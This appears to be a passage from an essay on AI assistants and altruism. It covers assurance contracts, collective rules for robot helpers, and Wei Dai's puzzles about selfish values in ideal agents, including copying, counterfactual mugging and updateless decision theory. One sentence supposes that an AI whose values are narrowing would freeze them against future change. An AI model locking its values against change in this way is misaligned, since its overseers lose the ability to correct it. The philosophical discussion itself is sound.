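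Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. When the money had been earned, most of List's dictators neither gave nor took any. This suggests that, by default, an assistant can assume its user would not want it to take from strangers or sabotage their plans, but should ask before giving away the user's money or time.

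These rules are less helpful with small harms. Pushing into a queue harms no one significantly, and Harriet may not mind if Robbie does it. But a developer with a hundred million users in effect decides for all of them at once. If every shopper sent a robot that pushed in, the robots would push past one another and the average shopper would get home no sooner. Developers should therefore judge such behaviour by what would happen if every copy of the assistant did it.

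Rules against harm do not help the peasants, because the nobles do not harm them by keeping their own income. Assistants can help in this case only by helping their owners reach an agreement.

### Bargaining on users' behalf

Bargaining is most promising in small groups. Suppose ten residents of a building would each pay up to 150 for a disabled neighbour to have a ramp, which costs 1,000. None of them would buy it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 100 for something they value at 150. Their assistants could privately ask each resident how much they would contribute, propose the deal and try again if somebody refused. Each resident would still have to approve the payment, since an assistant that guessed wrong would be giving away its user's money.

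In an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others do. If the ramp contract requires all ten residents to sign, one uncooperative resident can block it. If it requires only nine, each resident may hope that the other nine will pay.

Forethought calculates how much this matters in larger groups. Suppose 1,000 people value a dollar for the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar for themselves. Each can promise to pay $1 if at least 900 people sign, without knowing what the others will do. If the contract succeeds, everyone who signs gets a benefit worth $9 for their dollar. But in equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

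A contract can be very good for everybody and still be almost certain to fail. In a population of 100 million where each person could gain $900 for $1, the contract has only a 0.001 percent chance of success if people value the shared good at 0.001 percent of their own good. The chance rises to 99 percent if they value it at 0.1 percent.

Forethought expects advanced AI to make deals cheaper and promises more credible, but doubts that this will stop people from free-riding. AI might even give them new ways to do it. Someone who foresaw a deal could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and the organisers would leave them out, knowing they would refuse. A user today could more simply tell their assistant to say that they don't care. An assistant that followed Anthropic's rules on honesty would not say this if it knew it was false, though it could decline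 to discuss what its user wanted. The user could get round that by lying to the assistant.

Forethought has more hope for evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs no contract. The idea is that your choice is evidence of what other people who reason like you will choose, even people in distant parts of the universe who will never hear from you. If a noble's decision to give were strong evidence that the other nobles would give too, the noble could not expect to keep their own money while the rest paid. The argument depends on an unusual decision theory and on how closely people's choices are correlated, which nobody knows.

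With AI assistants, the correlation could be much stronger. If a thousand nobles ask copies of the same model the same question, they will probably get much the same advice. Each copy could recommend what would be best if all the copies recommended it, as the Kantian formula does. In the kingdom, that would be a gift of 45 percent. But a noble who wanted to free-ride could switch to a different assistant, since models differ widely in how readily they cooperate. An assistant that recommended the gift should also tell its noble that the recommendation depends on the other nobles giving, so the noble can decide whether to take the risk.

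### Leaving it to governments

For large groups, Forethought currently thinks the best approach is to distribute power widely and keep governments that can tax people for the goods they vote for. A tax prevents free-riding because people can't opt out, but it also forces them to pay for things they don't value, and a minority's favourite causes may get nothing. Social pressure is gentler, but Forethought expects it to work mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands of people.

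Governments face the same problem with one another. In Christiano's example, people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might send 10 percent of its redistribution abroad, but everyone would prefer an agreement that all the countries send 50 percent.

A government could also reduce the Somalia problem. Russell suggests that society might compensate Harriet for the use of Robbie's time, and that robots would coordinate so that they didn't all go to Somalia at once. Suppose a million owners voted for a rule that each robot must spend 15 minutes a day helping people in urgent need. That would provide 250,000 hours of help a day, and Harriet would still get her dinner. She might well vote for this even though she would never send Robbie away if she were acting alone.

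It is unclear whether real voters would do the same. The lack of binding agreements on foreign aid may mean that many voters care less about distant strangers than the nobles do about the peasants, or that they have already given what they consider their share. An assistant can't tell from its user's donations which is true of them. It can ask how they would vote, but it should not treat a vote for a shared rule as permission to give away the user's money when nobody else is giving.

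## What "me" refers to in theories of ideal agents

Every formula so far has a term for a person's own well-being, on the assumption that people know which life is theirs. In practice they do, but theorists find it surprisingly hard to define selfishness formally for a perfectly rational agent. This difficulty matters to anyone who wants an AI to act on what people would want if they were wiser.

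### A description of the world leaves out who you are

Suppose two hospital patients, Ingrid and Lena, wake up with no memory of who they are. A nurse gives both the same report, according to which Ingrid will recover within a week and Lena will be in pain for a year. Neither patient can tell from the report, however detailed it is, whether to feel relieved. She would also need to know which patient she is, and she can't learn that from a report that is equally accurate whoever reads it.

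An indexical preference is one that refers to "me", "here" or "now". A utility function over descriptions of the world cannot express such a preference. It can rank Ingrid's recovery above Lena's, but if both patients had this function, Lena would want Ingrid to recover at Lena's expense. A wish that both recover avoids this problem because it is the same whoever has it. Complete impartiality is therefore easier to write down than selfishness. Partial altruism has the same problem as selfishness, since λ is defined by comparing other people with "me".

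The computer engineer Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, described three ways to design a selfish agent.

The first is to make its utility depend only on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward signal it receives, works this way and needs no description of itself, because nobody else's perceptions reach it. One reader told Dai that this explained human selfishness well enough, since people are connected only to their own nervous systems. But people also want things they will never perceive, as when parents save for children who will outlive them. Another reader cared about the number of ducks in a pond near a childhood home. Someone who cared only about perceiving ducks would be just as happy with a drug that made them believe the pond was full.

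The second is to build a detailed, unchanging description of the agent into its utility function from the start. A manufacturer could do this for a robot. Dai rules it out for humans, because babies are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

The third design begins with an agent that cares about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If it wakes in a blue room, it stops caring about people who woke in rooms of other colours. When it reads its own name on the door, it stops caring about nearly everyone else. The agent needs no description of itself in advance, because it gets one from its experience. But this design seems to describe humans poorly. Newborn babies show no sign of caring equally about all humanity, and most adults still care about other people, or they would give nothing in dictator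 games. A version in which each observation reduces concern for others without ending it would fit adults better.

Dai thinks people may still resemble the perceiving or the narrowing agent, or may have started out like one of them and later acquired a fixed description of themselves.

### An egoist who is about to be copied

Dai's copying case shows what is wrong with the perceiving agent even if we ignore the ducks. Suppose a machine is about to make a perfect copy of you. Afterwards, one of the two people will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for themselves and 2 units for the other. If you are an egoist who expects an equal chance of being either person, the options look like this:

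| | Chooser takes 1 | Chooser gives the other 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to you before the copying | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value to the chooser afterwards | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other copy afterwards | 0 | 2 |

Before the copying, you want the chooser to give, but the chooser will also be an egoist and will take the 1 unit. Because you can predict this, you would sacrifice up to half a unit to have your brain altered first, so that both copies cared about each other.

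An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it would not want to change how it makes decisions. The egoist fails this test, and so does a mild altruist. A chooser with a λ of 0.6 towards the other copy would give the 2 units, since 0.6 × 2 is more than 1, but would refuse to give up 1 unit so that the other could have 1.5. Before the copying, you would want the chooser to accept any trade that gave the other copy more than it took from the chooser, and only a λ of 1 between the copies guarantees this.

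The narrowing agent has the same problem, because once the chooser learns which copy has to choose, it stops caring about the other. An agent with a fixed description of itself is consistent, but the results can be strange. If the description fits both copies, each cares about both equally. If it fits only the original, the new copy will devote its life to the original's comfort and have no interest in its own. Two copies of an ordinary selfish person would probably each look after themselves instead.

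### The same conflict without a copying machine

Nobody can copy people yet, but a coin toss can produce a similar conflict. In a thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging, a being called Omega can perfectly predict what you would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads.

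Before the toss, you want to be someone who pays, because that is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. The perceiving agent and the narrowing agent both refuse to pay, because they no longer give any weight to tails.

Dai had earlier proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. A UDT agent therefore pays the $10. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) compare the theory to utilitarianism applied to an agent's possible selves, since the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100.

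They also prove that an agent using one version of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan at once, so no earlier self ever has to trust a later one. Selfish people present a more basic difficulty, because UDT uses a utility function over whole worlds and so achieves consistency only for agents whose values don't refer to "me".

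### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Suppose you notice that your values are like the narrowing agent's and will keep putting you in conflict with your other selves. Dai asks whether you should freeze your values as they are now or rewind them to an earlier point.

An AI whose values are narrowing would freeze them, because by its current values, the best thing it can do is prevent itself from caring about less in future. A human might instead decide that letting observations change their values at all was a mistake, and try to undo the changes.

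In the copying case, a chooser who froze their values on learning that they were the chooser would take the 1 unit, although they would treat any later copies of themselves as equals. A chooser who rewound to just before the copying would give the other copy 2 units. One who rewound to before their first observation would give 2 units to a stranger just as readily, because they did not yet know who they would be. Dai points out that someone who rewinds that far is no longer selfish.

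Freezing has the advantage that you would choose it under your current values, but it also makes permanent whatever you happen to care about when you think of it. Rewinding avoids that but has no obvious stopping point. If you rewound to before you knew your income but after you knew your nationality, you would care equally about rich and poor people in your own country and not at all about foreigners. Dai also mentions a third option, staying inconsistent because you would rather not have an alien way of making decisions. He concludes only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical questions as altruism.

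### Is a pointer enough?

Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, replied that a brain doesn't need a detailed description of its owner, because it can point to its owner instead. He compared this to a number stored on a computer that gives the position of some data in a file. The number contains none of the data, but it can be used to locate the data as long as it stays on the same machine. In the same way, "me" can mean "whoever has this brain".

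Another reader of Dai's post suggested how a baby could become selfish, and the explanation seems to me a good one. On this account, infants first form the idea of a person, which applies to themselves and to others. They then learn to care about both, but more about themselves, because other people's feelings affect them less strongly than their own.

In Nesov's comparison, the same number leads to different data if you move it to another computer. Similarly, an assistant that copied Harriet's wish "I want to be comfortable" word for word would want comfort for itself. It has to replace "I" with "Harriet", which is easy as long as there is only one Harriet.

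If there are two copies of a person, the pointer doesn't determine which one counts. Each copy has the same pointer in a different brain, so each copy's "me" refers to itself and the chooser takes the 1 unit. To prevent this, the original could work out whom the pointer refers to before being copied and keep that answer, but this is the fixed description again. *Identity and quining in UDT* proposes that an agent should identify itself by its origin rather than its source code. Two copies of a person share an origin, so on this view both could count as "me", and the chooser would give the 2 units.

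### Two kinds of selfishness

Another possibility is that "selfish" has no definite meaning in such cases. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* considers a machine that tosses a coin and creates one person on heads and two on tails. Each new person can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails, without knowing how the coin landed. The question is how much a selfish person should pay for the ticket.

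Jack is one of the people the machine might create. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates both Jack and Roger. If it lands heads, it creates one of them, with equal chances. Jack doesn't care what happens if he never exists, so he counts only two outcomes. He loses the price x if the coin lands heads and he is created, which has a 1/4 chance, and he gains 1 − x if it lands tails, which has a 1/2 chance. He should therefore pay up to 67 cents.

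But suppose Jack and Roger would be exactly alike. Jack might then say that whoever the machine creates after heads is him, since only the name differs. On that view, he counts the loss in half of all cases and should pay at most 50 cents.

The same two prices are right for two kinds of altruist. Someone who wants the largest total well-being would pay up to 67 cents, because a win benefits two people and a loss hurts one, while someone who wants the highest average would pay up to 50 cents.

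Stuart Armstrong, who later worked with Mindermann on the limits of inferring preferences, had developed a version of updateless reasoning for such cases. At first Armstrong (2011) argued for the lower price. When others argued for the higher one, he concluded that both kinds of buyer were selfish. People formed their idea of selfishness in a world where everyone has a single future, and both kinds of buyer behave identically there. Once copies exist, somebody has to decide which of them matter, because the word "selfish" doesn't specify this.

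I think Armstrong is right about the word "me". His answer allows a consistent agent to be selfish in any of several ways, but it gives no guidance to a person who has to choose between them.

### Does the inconsistency matter?

Some people doubt that there is a problem to solve. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues, following the philosopher Brian Hedden, that you today and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers. On this view, your later self should do what is best from their own point of view, given the evidence they have. If the two of you together end up worse off, neither of you was necessarily irrational, because neither controlled both decisions.

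On this view, the egoist who is about to be copied should sign a binding contract if one is available. If there isn't one, the chooser takes the 1 unit, which is not a mistake. DiGiovanni adds that merely intending to give doesn't bind the chooser, any more than announcing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. People often keep promises because their conscience would trouble them if they didn't, and that gives the later self a reason of their own.

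Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of ideal agents, takes nearly the opposite view. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven unsolved problems, the first being that humans seem to have indexical values and UDT assumes they don't. Kosoy replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to do so is irrational. She compared this to the conflict between someone who sets an early alarm in the evening and the same person who switches it off in the morning. She thought rational people would settle both conflicts by negotiating with themselves.

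Negotiation works better in the alarm case than in the copying case. The person in bed will go to bed again tonight and want tomorrow's self to cooperate. After the copying, the chooser will never need anything from the other copy, so has no reason to bargain. Kosoy's argument therefore supports making a commitment beforehand, which DiGiovanni would also recommend if the commitment were binding. They disagree about what the chooser should do when nobody has made one.

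Dai was not persuaded that the problem was close to a solution, and still called most of the seven "wide open". Kosoy's theory also has trouble with experiences worse than death, a problem she considers much more serious than its treatment of copies.

Even if Kosoy is right, her argument gives people a reason to care about their copies but not about their neighbours. In the discussion of Dai's 2023 post, another reader gave a separate argument for much wider cooperation. In this thought experiment, an agent wakes up and finds its own utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening it, the agent could commit to cooperating with every other agent in the same position, since it might turn out to be any of them. But people never have such a moment. As DiGiovanni says of a similar argument, there was no earlier self who could have made the commitment. A person may still find the thought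 experiment a good reason to be kinder, but that is a moral conviction, and someone without it isn't being inconsistent.

### Would a wiser person still put themselves first?

These questions would matter in practice if an AI acted on idealised values rather than the ones people have now. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The proposal could preserve, reduce or remove people's self-regard, depending on what self-regard is and how the AI extrapolates.

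If self-regard is something people value, more knowledge need not change it. Someone who understood everything about a stranger's pain could still care more about their own. But one reader of Dai's 2011 post wondered whether people are really altruists who mistakenly feel that other people's experiences are less real than theirs. In that case, asking what they would want "if they knew more" would correct the mistake and remove the selfishness. The same reader doubted that brain science alone could decide between these accounts, because distinguishing values from errors is partly a moral judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion about inferring values from behaviour.

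The philosopher Derek Parfit offers a reason to expect self-regard to shrink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, philosophers have long assumed that a person has special reason to care about their own future because it is theirs. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) defends the view that being the same person over time consists only in other facts, such as links of memory and character. He concludes that we can't defend the traditional idea of prudence, on which a rational person cares equally about every part of their own future.

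Suppose you give your own well-being in 30 years a weight of 1 and a stranger's a weight of 0.1. If Parfit persuades you to halve the first weight and leave the second alone, your λ for the stranger, measured against your future self, doubles to 0.2. But your pleasure today still has a weight of 1, so you might respond by saving less for retirement and spending the money on yourself now. Parfit's argument is therefore more certain to weaken prudence than selfishness.

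The charity experiments described earlier offer a little evidence about what happens when people reflect. People were more willing to correct where they gave than how much they gave. A few minutes of reflection is very different from the process Yudkowsky had in mind, but these results don't support the idea that better-informed people automatically become impartial.

The differences could be large. Suppose a machine divides 100 units between you and one stranger according to your idealised values, and each person's well-being rises as the logarithm of what they get. If the machine keeps your λ at 0.1, you get 91 units. If it raises your λ to 0.2, you get 83, and if it returns you to complete impartiality, you get 50. With billions of strangers instead of one, an impartial version of you would leave you almost nothing, as in the Somalia problem.

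Keeping self-regard makes agreement harder. Nearly everyone would endorse the sentence "I want my own life to go well", but each person who says it wants a different outcome. An AI would therefore find much more agreement by comparing the sentences people endorse than by comparing the outcomes they want. People might still agree on a rule, such as giving everyone a secure share to use as they like.

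That would also be the safer choice while nobody knows how reflection would affect self-regard. If a machine wrongly leaves people some of their selfishness, those who turn out to be more generous can still give their share away, whereas if it wrongly removes their selfishness, they may have nothing left to keep. However, people in urgent need would have to wait for help until the others had finished reflecting.
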